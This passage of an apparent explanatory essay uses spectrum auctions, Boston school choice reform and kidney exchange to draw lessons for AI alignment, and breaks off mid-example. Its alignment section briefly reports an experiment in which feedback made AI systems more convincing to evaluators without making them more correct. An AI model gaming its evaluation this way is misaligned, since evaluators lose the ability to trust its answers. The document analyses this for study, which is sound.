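# Lessons for AI alignment from computed markets and public allocation: auctions, school choice and kidney exchange

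## What a mechanism is and what computers do in it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people who hold information the rule-writer lacks. Since the 1990s, governments, hospitals and companies have applied it on a large scale, using computer-run rules to sell radio spectrum, assign school places, match kidney donors with patients and sell online advertising. The people subject to these rules have their own interests and can often adjust their behavior to serve them. Developers of artificial intelligence face a related difficulty, because an AI system pursues the objective they specified, which may not be the one they intended. The allocation systems offer about three decades of experience, including many failures, with applying stated objectives to real people.

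A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what participants report or bid into an outcome, such as who gets what and who pays how much. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) describes his version as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a central office, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The *designer* chooses the rules, the *operator* runs them, and the *participants* report or bid under them. One company can be both designer and operator, as advertising platforms usually are.

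The difficulty is *private information*. A buyer knows what she would pay, a family knows which school it prefers, and a hospital knows which patients it has. The designer needs these facts to choose a good outcome but has to ask for them, and the people who answer may gain by misreporting.

### What designers ask of a mechanism

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no participant can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Let *t* be a participant's true information, *t′* any false report, *r* the reports of everyone else, *f* the rule and *u* the participant's payoff. The rule is strategy-proof if *u*(*f*(*t*, *r*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*f*(*t′*, *r*), *t*) for every participant and every choice of *t*, *t′* and *r*. A weaker standard, Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility, requires only that truthful reporting give each participant the best payoff on average when everyone else is also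 truthful.

A mechanism is *individually rational* if it leaves no participant worse off than if they had stayed out. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Even a very unequal division can be Pareto-efficient.

*Stability* matters where two sides choose each other. Roth (2009), in *What Have We Learned from Market Design?*, explains it using the clearinghouse that places new American doctors in hospitals, where a matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Regions of Britain's National Health Service tried various matching rules after their own markets for new doctors broke down in the 1960s. The unstable rules mostly failed and the stable ones survived. Because the regions also differed in other ways, Kagel and Roth tested Edinburgh's stable rule and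 Newcastle's unstable one in a laboratory, keeping everything else the same, and found that the rules alone could account for the difference. A stable matching may not exist when married couples want jobs near each other, but Roth reports that clearinghouses have very seldom run into that problem.

### A second-price auction with bids of 100 and 80

Suppose Ana would pay up to 100 for an object and Ben up to 80, and neither knows the other's figure. In a *second-price auction*, both submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. If both bid honestly, Ana wins and pays 80, which is 20 less than the most she would have paid, and Ben pays nothing.

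Ana cannot do better by underbidding. Any bid above 80 still wins at a price of 80, and any bid below 80 loses her an object worth 100 to her that she could have had for 80. Overbidding doesn't help either. A bid of 150 makes no difference against Ben, but against a rival who had bid 120 she would pay 120 for something worth 100 to her. Ben could win only by bidding over 100, and he would then pay 100 for an object he values at 80. If he bids 60 instead, he lowers Ana's price and gains nothing himself. The same reasoning holds for any numbers. A bidder's own bid decides only whether she buys, while the highest rival bid sets the price. She wants to buy whenever that price is below her value, and if she bids her true value, she buys in exactly those cases.

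The Columbia economist William Vickrey made this argument in 1961 in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, on the condition that bidders do not collude. If Ana paid Ben to bid 10, she would save 70. The rule also depends on an honest operator, because a seller who has seen the bids could add a false bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 80. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold and certify the bids. Strategy-proofness therefore protects against one participant lying alone, but not against collusion or a dishonest operator.

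In a *first-price auction* the winner pays her own bid. If Ana bids her true value of 100, she gains nothing by winning, so she has to bid less. How much less depends on what she expects Ben to bid. Vickrey solved the simplest case, in which each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a common ceiling *M*. With *N* bidders, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their true value, which is half when there are two bidders. If Ben always bids half his value, a bid of *b* beats him with probability 2*b*/*M*. Ana's expected gain is then (100 − *b*) × 2*b*/*M*, which is largest at *b* = 50. By the same reasoning, Ben bids 40.

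Ana still wins, and the seller earns the same on average under either rule. But this holds only if bidders are alike and calculate well. When they differ, the person who values the object less can win a first-price auction. Bidders also have to spend effort guessing about their rivals, and Vickrey considered avoiding that guesswork one of the main advantages of the second-price rule.

### The revelation principle

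A mechanism is in equilibrium when each participant's behavior is the best reply to the others'. The *revelation principle* states that a mechanism that asks people for their private information, with honesty as an equilibrium, can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, explain why by imagining a layer of software between the participants and the original rules. In the first-price auction, Ana reports a value of 100 to the software and it bids 50 for her, while Ben reports 80 and it bids 40. Neither has a reason to lie, because the software already shades each bid in its user's interest. A designer looking for the best rule can therefore ignore every mechanism in which people lie, which greatly narrows the search.

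The honesty in this example is the weaker kind, because Ana does best by telling the truth only if Ben does too and the software has the right probabilities. The principle yields a strategy-proof mechanism only when each participant in the original mechanism had a best move regardless of what the others did.

It also assumes that the designer can commit to the rules. A buyer who reveals today what she would pay may face a higher price tomorrow if the seller is free to use that information. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) develops a different version of the principle for designers who can commit only for a short time.

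The revelation principle also makes a less obvious assumption about which equilibrium people play. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, notes that the principle guarantees an honest equilibrium but not that it is the only one. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proved that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that participants will play the equilibrium she likes best. Where at least two participants hold private information, she must also know the probabilities behind it. In Whitmeyer's example, two people each want to do whatever the other does, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium, and so is both lying. Adding an extra message to the mechanism removes the bad equilibrium, which a mechanism that asks only for the truth cannot do. Payments largely solve the problem of multiple equilibria.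 When values are private and independent, and the designer can set payments freely, she can make honesty the only equilibrium at almost no cost to herself. School choice and kidney exchange operate without money, so their designers cannot use this solution.

### What no mechanism can do

The revelation principle also helps to prove impossibility, because if no honest mechanism can reach a result, no mechanism can. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* gives the example of a piano sale in which the owner and the possible buyer each know only their own valuation. Suppose both name a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. The owner will name more than her true value, because she gets a better price in most trades and loses only those that were barely worth making. The buyer will name less than his true value for the same reason. If both values are equally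 likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then even in the best equilibrium they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least a quarter. They therefore trade in 9 cases out of 32, although trade would benefit both in 16. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism does better on average if participation is voluntary and nobody subsidizes the trade.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite two years later proved what is now called the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which concerns rules for choosing one outcome on behalf of a group. If there are at least three possible outcomes, participants may rank them in any order, and the rule involves no randomness, then the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one person's favorite always wins. In familiar elections, for example, a voter whose favorite cannot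 win often does better by voting for her second choice.

Dropping any one of these assumptions makes a strategy-proof rule possible. With two outcomes, majority voting is strategy-proof. So is drawing one ballot at random and obeying it, though few people would want to make public decisions that way. The most useful option is to limit the preferences people can have. Suppose three colleagues want the office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from that ideal. If the thermostat is set to the average of their reports, the third can report 31 and get exactly 23. If it is set to the middle report, the temperature is 20, and she can't raise it by exaggerating.

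Auctions escape because the model assumes that bidders care only about what they themselves get and pay. School choice escapes similarly, because the model assumes that a family cares only about its own child's place. This assumption allows deferred acceptance, a procedure that fills places provisionally, to be strategy-proof for families. Both assumptions are simplifications, and the guarantee may fail where they do not hold.

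### Three jobs for a computer

In the simplest kind of automation, people write the whole rule and a computer runs it. In school choice, a district picks a procedure, families rank schools, and a program applies the procedure to the rankings. The spectrum auctions of the 1990s used software in the same way, to collect bids and enforce the rules. Early online ad auctions ranked and priced ads by a formula that engineers had written. Anyone who had the rule and the participants' rankings or bids could recompute the result, given enough time.

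Elsewhere people write the rules, but an optimizer takes over a step that is too hard to do by hand. In kidney exchange, the clearest case, people decide what to maximize and the optimizer determines who gets a kidney. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another such patient, or join a longer cycle in which each donor gives to the next patient. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets*, developed methods for finding the best set of cycles in a nationwide pool. According to *Finding long chains in kidney exchange*, maximizing transplants under limits on the size of exchanges is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. The paper uses integer programming, which optimizes over whole-number choices, here whether each transplant goes ahead.

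Spectrum sales moved into this category with the US incentive auction of 2016–17, in which the government bought broadcasting rights from television stations and packed the remaining stations into fewer channels. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains that such an auction must check hundreds of thousands of times whether a set of stations can fit without interference. If the solver runs out of time, the auction treats the answer as no, and the government may buy a station it did not need or pay too much for one. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) found in simulations that replacing the auction's custom-built solver with an off-the-shelf program raised the government's costs and lowered efficiency under the same auction rules.

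The third job is to search for the rules, an approach called *automated mechanism design* that Conitzer and Sandholm proposed in 2002. The computer receives the number of participants, the preferences they might have, the probability of each, and an objective, and it returns the non-manipulable rule that best meets the objective. Because the rule needs to work only for the preferences in that setting, the search can sometimes avoid the impossibility result of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Online advertising has begun to use the approach. *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms* (2025) describes a learned auction rule that was fully deployed on a shopping platform after a month-long test in which revenue rose by 1.87%. People still choose the objective and the constraints, but they may not be able to understand the rule the computer returns.

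### Alignment, and three questions for every case

*Alignment*, in artificial intelligence, is the problem of getting a system to do what people intend when it pursues the objective they gave it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that stands in for it during training. A sound proof checker closes the gap for proving a precisely stated theorem, but nothing so exact exists for driving "safely and comfortably". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A mechanism also has an *objective*, such as revenue, transplants or satisfied preferences, and the objective is *misspecified* if it differs from what the designer or the public wanted. People use "misalignment"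 both for departure from a specified target and for harmful results, but an allocation rule can do what its designers meant and still do harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for keeping the two meanings apart and for judging a system against intentions fixed beforehand.

The first question about any of these systems is whether participants gamed the rules. A proof of strategy-proofness partly answers this in advance, but it covers only the moves included in the model. Bidders who collude or hospitals that withhold patients may be making moves outside it.

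To judge whether a system's objective matched the intention behind it, we compare what the system maximized with what designers and public bodies said they wanted before it ran. The two can differ even when every participant is honest. They can also differ because the designer's interests are not the public's, as when a seller writes the auction rules.

A mechanism can also be judged by its *legitimacy*, which is acceptance by those affected that the rules, and the body that set them, have the right to decide. Economists' nearest formal concept is individual rationality, which covers only whether people do better inside the mechanism than outside it. A family can get a better school than it would have had otherwise and still deny that a school board's algorithm had the right to choose.

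## Spectrum auctions in the 1990s: bidders exploit the rules

In 1990 New Zealand began selling rights to use radio spectrum. On the advice of the consulting firm NERA, the government held sealed-bid second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidders can safely bid what the rights are worth to them. In two results that became notorious, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000 (McMillan 1994, *Selling Spectrum Rights*).

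These prices could arise without cheating because some lots attracted almost no competition and the government had set no reserve price, the minimum below which a seller keeps the item. The format also exposed the winners' bargains, because anyone could compare a firm's bid with what it paid. Milgrom (2004), in *Putting Auction Theory to Work*, reports that consultants had projected revenue of NZ$250 million and that the sales raised NZ$36 million. To avoid further embarrassment, the government switched to first-price auctions, in which winners pay what they bid. Bidders in these auctions bid less than the item is worth to them, so the change did not guarantee higher revenue, but it hid the winners' profits from the public.

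The problem may have been the forecast more than the auction. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that New Zealand's cellular licenses and similar American ones had very similar prices after adjusting for demographics, although the US government sold its licenses by a different method.

A less visible fault was that the government sold similar licenses in separate, simultaneous auctions. It offered seven nearly identical television licenses this way. The Totalisator Agency Board, a betting agency, bid NZ$401,000 on six of them and won one, for NZ$100,000. The seventh, on which it had not bid, went to a company called BCL that had offered only NZ$255,124. Vickrey's argument for honest bidding applies to the sale of a single object. A firm that wants one of seven similar licenses may win several if it bids its full value on all of them, but if it bids on only one, it may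 lose that one while an equivalent license sells cheaply. First-price bidding did not spare bidders from having to guess where to bid.

### How the American auction worked

Before the United States used auctions, regulators compared applicants for spectrum licenses in hearings that could take years. In 1982 Congress allowed lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licenses, many from speculators who planned to resell them. By 1993 Congress also wanted to raise money. A speaker in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) recalls that a 1990 budget law required new revenue to cover new spending. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to hold auctions that would promote efficient use of spectrum, speed up new technology, spread licenses among many kinds of applicants and recover part of the spectrum's value for the public.

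Neither the FCC nor the telephone companies had experience with auctions, so both hired economists. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson worked for Pacific Telesis, Preston McAfee for AirTouch, and John McMillan for the FCC (Sönmez 2023, *Minimalist Market Design*). McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie write in *The Greatest Auction in History* that the academics were generally unwilling to defend their clients' goals when these conflicted with the public interest, though McAfee was partly describing his own conduct. The FCC adopted a *simultaneous ascending auction*, based largely on the proposals of Milgrom, Wilson and McAfee.

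The auction opened all the licenses for bidding at once. Selling them one after another would have forced bidders to guess the prices of later licenses. When RCA sold seven similar satellite transponders in sequence in 1981, the first went for $14.4 million and the sixth for $10.7 million, as McAfee recounts in *Auction Design for the Real World*. The highest-paying buyer sued, and the FCC nullified the results. Any order would also have favored some companies over others, and supporters of sequential sales could not agree on one.

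In each round of the auction, companies bid on any licenses they wanted, and the FCC then posted the highest bid on each license and the minimum for the next round, usually 5% or 10% higher. A company that lost its lead on one license could move to a cheaper substitute, which tended to equalize the prices of similar licenses. Milgrom argued that large steps would reduce efficiency only slightly. The wrong bidder wins only if the top two values are within one step of each other, and the loss is then at most one step, so a 10% step reduces efficiency by on the order of 1%.

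Bidding in rounds created a new problem, because every bidder would prefer to wait and see what the others did. The *activity rule* discouraged waiting. A bidder's deposit set its initial eligibility, the quantity of licenses it could bid for. In every round it had to be active on a required share of its current eligibility, either by holding the highest bid or by making a new one. Its eligibility for the next round was the smaller of its current eligibility and its activity divided by the required share. For example, a bidder with eligibility for 12 licenses and a 50% requirement had to be active on six. If it was active on only four, its eligibility fell to eight, and it could not regain the four it had lost. In the first auctions, the requirement rose from 33% to 67% and then to 100%.

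The *closing rule* kept every license open until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. McAfee had proposed closing each license separately once bidding on it stopped, but a bidder who lost one license late in the auction might have found its substitutes already sold. Finally, a bidder who withdrew a winning bid owed the difference if the license later sold for less. A satellite television sale in Australia had shown the need for this penalty. The sale required no deposits, and bidders withdrew their highest offers, so one price fell from A$212 million to A$117 million.

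The FCC did not allow all-or-nothing bids on packages of licenses, so a company that needed two neighboring licenses could win only one and end up with half a network. Package bids would have removed this risk, but they would have complicated the auction, and several small bidders might have failed to coordinate to outbid one large package bid.

The first auction, in July 1994, offered ten nationwide paging licenses and raised $617 million, according to CEPA's *Spectrum auction note* (2023). The five largest licenses were equivalent, and each sold for exactly $80 million. In New Zealand, five of the seven television licenses had earlier sold for NZ$401,000 each, but the other two had sold for NZ$200,000 and NZ$100,000.

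### Threats in the last three digits

McAfee and colleagues recall that the designers did not expect organized conspiracy to be a problem. But the information that helped a company find a cheaper substitute also let it see who was bidding against it and what else that rival wanted.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999) studied the sale of the D, E and F blocks of mobile telephone spectrum in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*. The sale ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered three licenses in each of 493 numbered markets. Competition was light. Bids often ran into the millions of dollars, so a bidder could use the last three digits of a bid to give a market's number at almost no cost.

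US West and McLeod were competing for a license in market 378, Rochester, Minnesota. McLeod held the highest bids in Waterloo and Marshalltown, Iowa, at $287,000 and $56,000, and US West had shown no recent interest in either. The bids then went as follows.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
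| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

The "378" at the end of US West's Waterloo bid pointed McLeod to Rochester. McLeod raised its own Waterloo bid by $58,000 to retake the license, then bid once more in Rochester. US West responded the same way in Marshalltown, and McLeod gave up Rochester. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the US Department of Justice on the matter, stress that the evidence is circumstantial and that they make no claim about what any bidder intended.

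A search of all 23,157 bids found 37 bouts of retaliation, of which 19 succeeded. Coding messages in the digits of bids seems to have mattered little, since 12 of the 23 bouts with coded bids succeeded, as did 7 of the 14 without them. Only six of the 153 bidders used these tactics regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered.

How much they gained is harder to establish. Cramton and Schwartz estimated the revenue lost on licenses won through successful retaliation at $12 million to $17 million, in a sale that raised more than $2 billion. They considered this a poor measure of the damage, because bidders retaliate only where a rival is already pushing up the price, and the most effective threats don't show up in the bids. They therefore also compared what bidders paid on the D and E blocks, where the six paid about $2.50 per person covered and everyone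 else paid $4.34. Part of that gap comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, they estimated $3.06 for the six and $4.41 for the others. Intimidation could explain the remaining gap, but so could other differences between the companies, such as better judgment about when to stop.

### Demand reduction

Bidders can also keep prices down without threatening anyone, by asking for less than they want. Economists call this *demand reduction*. Suppose two companies compete for two identical licenses, each worth 80 to the first company and 60 to the second. One price applies to both licenses and rises until the companies together want no more than two. A company that lowers its demand cannot raise it again.

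If both companies honestly ask for two licenses, the price rises to 60, where the second company drops out. The first wins both and gains 2 × (80 − 60) = 40, while the seller receives 120. If each asks for only one license at the start, the auction ends at a price of zero. The first company gains 80, the second gains 60, and the seller gets nothing. One license also goes to the company that values it at 60 rather than the one that values it at 80.

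The companies can see the advantage of settling for one license each without knowing each other's values. Suppose each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A company with value *v* that holds out for both licenses wins them only if its rival's value *x* is lower, and it then gains 2(*v* − *x*). Its expected gain is *v*²/100, which is less than the *v* it gets by settling for one license at a price of zero. For the first company, whose value is 80, holding out has an expected gain of 64, while settling gives a certain 80. If it cuts its demand to one license, its rival faces the same calculation and does best to follow at once. Cramton and Schwartz use this case to show that an open auction can make demand reduction more tempting than a sealed auction does, because each bidder can see the other reduce its demand and respond.

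The activity rule adds some risk in practice, because a bidder that cuts demand permanently loses eligibility even if its rival does not follow. Some newer formats remove that risk. *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022) analyzes a design in which a company can place an extra bid for a small quantity while keeping the right to demand a large one later. Sellers can likewise withhold supply, as owners of several television stations could in the incentive auction of 2016–17.

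### The C block: high bids and unpaid debts

Congress had asked the FCC to spread licenses widely, so the FCC reserved another band, the C block, for smaller companies, gave them a 25% discount and let them pay in installments. The auction ran from December 1995 to May 1996, and its winners promised $10.1 billion. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, report an average price of $1.33 per megahertz per person covered, compared with $0.50 for the A and B blocks, where large companies could bid.

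Installments encourage high bids because a buyer who can default does not bear the full loss if the license turns out to be worth little. Suppose a license will prove to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. A buyer who must pay in full can bid up to 100 without expecting a loss. A buyer who pays 10% down, and would lose only that deposit by defaulting, can bid up to about 136. If the license is worth 150, she keeps it and gains about 14. If it is worth 50, she defaults and loses her deposit of about 14. An auction among such buyers favors those most willing to gamble, although the government wanted winners who would pay and build working telephone networks.

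Bidders broke many of these promises. NextWave, which had won 37% of the spectrum with bids of $4.2 billion, went bankrupt and became the largest defaulter in the FCC's auction history. BDPCS, which had won 17 licenses in cities including Seattle and Phoenix, also defaulted. In 2000–01 the FCC tried to resell licenses from the defaulters and received bids of almost $17 billion, but NextWave used bankruptcy law to keep its licenses, and most of those bids did not lead to sales. NextWave later sold licenses in 23 markets to Verizon for $3 billion.

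The loan terms probably explain much, but not all, of the original price. Bajari and Yeo report that adjusting for them lowers the average from $1.33 to about $0.80, which removes roughly two-thirds of the gap with the A and B blocks. Stronger competition or optimism may explain the rest. The policy also did little to spread ownership. Five bidders won more than two-thirds of the C-block spectrum, and most of the winners eventually merged with larger carriers.

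### Did the repairs work?

The FCC kept the basic design and changed the parts that bidders had exploited. After the D, E and F sale, it replaced typed bids with *click-box bidding*, in which a bidder chooses from a short menu of amounts that the FCC calculates. This made coded digits impossible. The FCC also limited withdrawals, which bidders had occasionally used as signals.

Bajari and Yeo compared four large auctions to see whether bidding changed. In the C-block auction, where bidders typed their own amounts, 49% of bids exceeded the required minimum. In the 2000–01 resale and a 2006 auction, where bidders chose from nine amounts per license, between 1% and 2% did. The menu did not force this drop, since bidders could still have chosen higher amounts. But the later auctions also had minimum opening bids and a different mix of companies, and Bajari and Yeo do not claim to have isolated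 the effect of the menu.

With click boxes, bidders could still retaliate without coded bids. In the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid on a license covering Hawaii, where T-Mobile had led for about 60 rounds. T-Mobile immediately reclaimed Hawaii and, in the same round, bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading. It was T-Mobile's only bid on Columbia in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

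The FCC had decided to hide bidders' identities in the 2006 auction only if competition looked weak, meaning that bidders were eligible to bid on less than three times the spectrum for sale. The ratio was 3.04, so identities stayed visible. In 2008 the FCC hid them, over the objections of smaller companies that said they needed to know what the large carriers were buying, partly to reassure their lenders. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, apparent retaliation fell from 38 bouts in 2006 to 17 in 2008, although the later auction had more than twice as many bids. Some of the 17 are probably coincidences, since bidders could no longer see whom they were punishing, and so probably are some of the 38. The evidence supports hiding identities but doesn't show how much collusion it prevented.

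The FCC stopped offering installments in 1997 but kept the discounts for small companies. By 2008, no later default had matched NextWave's, even though the auctions of 2006 and 2008 together raised almost $33 billion. The average price in the 2000–01 resale was above $4 even without installments, so high bids alone are not a sign of bad loan terms. The discounts and the licenses reserved for small companies still gave larger companies a reason to pose as small ones. After the resale, a lawsuit accused AT&T of using another bidder, Alaska Native Wireless, as a front to get these benefits.

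### Better than a lottery?

Hearings and lotteries, the methods used before auctions, were easy to improve on. Lottery winners often had no intention of running a telephone business, and real operators had to buy licenses from them one by one. Twelve years later, ownership of the cellular spectrum was still fragmented. In the FCC's second paging auction, by contrast, four bidders each assembled a nationwide license from regional licenses on a single frequency. The auctions also raised money that the older methods had left with the winners. *Spectrum Auctions*, a reference page citing the FCC's own totals, lists more than $233 billion from over 100 auctions since 1994.

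Revenue is an imperfect measure of success, because a seller can also raise it by restricting supply. And prices did not always even out as the designers had hoped. Milgrom and his co-authors later reported that one newcomer in the 2006 auction bought nearly nationwide coverage for about a third less than established carriers paid for equivalent spectrum, saving more than $1 billion. The C block auction did more serious harm. Congress had wanted auctions to speed up new services, but the ownership of many C block licenses was still in dispute almost five years after the auction. The coded threats of 1996 seem minor by comparison. Even if they cost the government far more than the direct estimates suggest, the auction in which bidders made them still raised over $2 billion for licenses that a lottery would have given away.

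## School choice from 2003: rules that made honesty safe

School districts don't charge for places, so they cannot use prices to find out which families want a school most. Many ask families to rank schools instead. When a school has more applicants than seats, the district orders the applicants by *priority*, usually favoring children who live nearby or have a sibling at the school, and breaks ties by lottery. Until 2005, Boston's method of combining rankings and priorities gave many families a reason not to rank their favorite school first. Economists persuaded the city to adopt a rule that let families safely rank it first.

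### The same three students under two rules

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, then C, while student 3 prefers B, then A, then C. School A gives priority to student 1, then 2, then 3. School B gives student 2 priority over student 3.

Under the *Boston mechanism*, the district starts by looking only at first choices, and the places it gives out are final. If everyone ranks honestly, students 1 and 2 both apply to A, and student 1 gets it. Student 3 applies to B and gets it. In the second step, student 2 applies to B, where she has priority over student 3, but it is already full. In the third step she gets C, her last choice.

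Student 2 can do better by ranking B first. She and student 3 then apply to B in the same step, and she gets the seat because she has higher priority. But she has to give up her chance at A to use that priority.

*Deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, uses the same rankings and priorities, but no place is final until the end. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally holds the highest-priority applicants it has room for and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. Each school then compares its new applicants with those it is holding and again keeps those with the highest priority. The procedure ends when no school rejects anyone.

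When the students rank schools honestly, A holds student 1 and rejects student 2, while B holds student 3. Student 2 then applies to B, which takes her and rejects student 3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1, and then to C, which has room. Student 2 gets a place at B, which she could get under the Boston mechanism only by misreporting her preferences.

Ranking A first did not hurt her chances at B, because those depended on her priority there and not on how highly she had ranked it. Lester Dubins and David Freedman in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, proved more generally that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students, as long as they can rank every school they would accept. It also leaves no *justified envy*, meaning that no student misses a place she wanted while someone with lower priority gets it. This is the same stability as in the doctors' clearinghouses, with priorities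 in place of the hospitals' preferences.

### How Boston changed its rule

Tayfun Sönmez had already tried to reform one assignment system, Turkish university admissions. In 1997 he told officials that their procedure could give students worse places than deferred acceptance would. The officials ran both procedures on that year's data, which covered more than a million students, and got identical results, so they kept their own. Sönmez concluded that he should look for a system whose faults were more obvious to the people it affected.

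In 2003 Tayfun Sönmez and Atila Abdulkadiroğlu published a critique of the mechanism used in Boston and several other American districts. The *Boston Globe* reported on the critique and interviewed parents, who said it would be a huge relief simply to write down the school they wanted. That October, school officials met with Sönmez, Abdulkadiroğlu, Alvin Roth and Roth's student Parag Pathak.

Boston school officials doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall asking them which elementary school was the most popular. The officials named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, they said of course not, because you can't get into the Lyndon without priority. The district's own guide told parents that they would have a better chance of their "first choice" (the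 quotation marks are the guide's) if they considered less popular schools.

The district supplied its records so that the economists could test the point. In 2001–02, 151 students ranked the Lyndon first and only 45 ranked it second. Those 45 had no chance of getting in, because the first-choice applicants outnumbered the seats. Some decline between first and second choices could occur even if parents ranked schools honestly, but most schools in the same zone showed a much smoother pattern. Parents seem to have understood this problem less well at citywide schools, which gave no priority to neighbors. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and was the first choice of 618 students, yet another 536 wasted their second choice on it.

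Such mistakes could leave a child without a place at any school on the family's list. Among elementary school applicants, 391 ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second and had only a lottery number in their favor at the first. Of these, 29% got no school on their list. The economists also studied 159 children who had ranked more than one school and received none of them. They calculated that 64% of these children would have received another school on their list if the family had deleted the oversubscribed schools from the top. This figure comes from changing one list at a time. If all the families had made the change together, some would have taken places from each other or from other children.

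The records also give reason to doubt the district's best-looking statistic, that between 77% and 86% of students, depending on the grade, got the school they had ranked first. The Boston mechanism's objective was to grant first choices, and families responded by ranking schools they expected to get. The percentage could therefore rise without any more children attending the school they wanted. The objective was misspecified, and pursuing it distorted the rankings the district needed to detect the problem. The district had also been using these rankings to judge which schools were popular.

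The economists offered Boston two strategy-proof replacements, deferred acceptance and *top trading cycles*. A city task force preferred top trading cycles, in which a student can in effect trade her priority at one school for another student's priority elsewhere. School officials recommended deferred acceptance instead. They had granted priorities for specific reasons, such as keeping siblings together, and did not want families trading them. They also thought the trades would be hard to explain and might tempt families to keep strategizing.

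Families might still submit the same strategic lists out of habit. Abdulkadiroğlu and his co-authors ran the old lists through the new rule and found that 73.7% of elementary school students would get their stated first choice, compared with 77.9% under the Boston mechanism. The change would therefore do little damage even if nobody changed their behavior. The Boston School Committee unanimously adopted the reform on July 20, 2005.

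### Strategic and sincere families

Economists usually value strategy-proofness because it yields accurate information. Boston's superintendent, Thomas Payzant, defended it as fairer, arguing that it would reduce the harm to parents who strategized badly or not at all. The West Zone Parents Group, whose roughly 180 members met to discuss how to fill in the form, wanted to keep the old rule, and its leader asked the city to give parents better information instead.

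This opposition was puzzling because, in theory, if all families strategize and know one another's preferences and priorities, deferred acceptance gives every student a place at least as good as she would get in any equilibrium of the Boston mechanism. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) explained the opposition by dividing families into strategic ones, who submit the ranking that gets them the best result given everyone else's rankings, and sincere ones, who always rank schools honestly.

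Suppose that in the earlier example student 3 also prefers A to B to C. Under deferred acceptance, student 2 gets B and student 3 gets C. Under the Boston mechanism, a strategic student 3 knows she cannot beat student 1 to A, so she ranks B first. If student 2 is sincere, she ranks A first, loses it, and finds that B is full. Student 3 has then taken a place from student 2, who had higher priority. Student 3 benefits if student 2 never learns how the system works, because student 2 could get B by ranking it first.

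Pathak and Sönmez proved that in equilibrium, strategic students effectively gain priority over sincere students at every school the sincere students did not rank first. In at least one equilibrium, every strategic student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Not all sincere students lose, since one can gain at another's expense. In the original example, student 3 got into school B by honestly ranking it first.

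The theorem assumes that families know each other's preferences and that schools have strict priority orders, but real districts put many children in the same priority class. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) showed that in large markets of this kind, many sincere students can prefer the Boston mechanism and many strategic ones can prefer deferred acceptance, as well as the reverse. The fairness case for Boston's reform therefore rests more firmly on the city's records, which show families making avoidable mistakes, than on a general rule about which students benefit. Even in those records, the families who made the clearest mistakes were only slightly more likely than others to be Black or to qualify for subsidized school lunches.

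### Can gaming carry useful information?

At a public hearing in 2004, a Boston parent complained that the reform would take away "the little power that parents have to prioritize". The complaint has a serious argument behind it. A ranking shows which schools a family prefers but not how strongly, and a family that takes a risk on its first choice shows something about how much it wants that school.

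*Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009; final version 2011) gives an example with three students who all prefer school A to B and B to C. Each school has one seat and no priorities. Students 1 and 2 value A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, while student 3 values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. All three value C at zero. Under deferred acceptance they rank the schools honestly and a lottery decides, so each student has a one-third chance of each school. Because each student's values sum to 1, each has an expected value of one-third.

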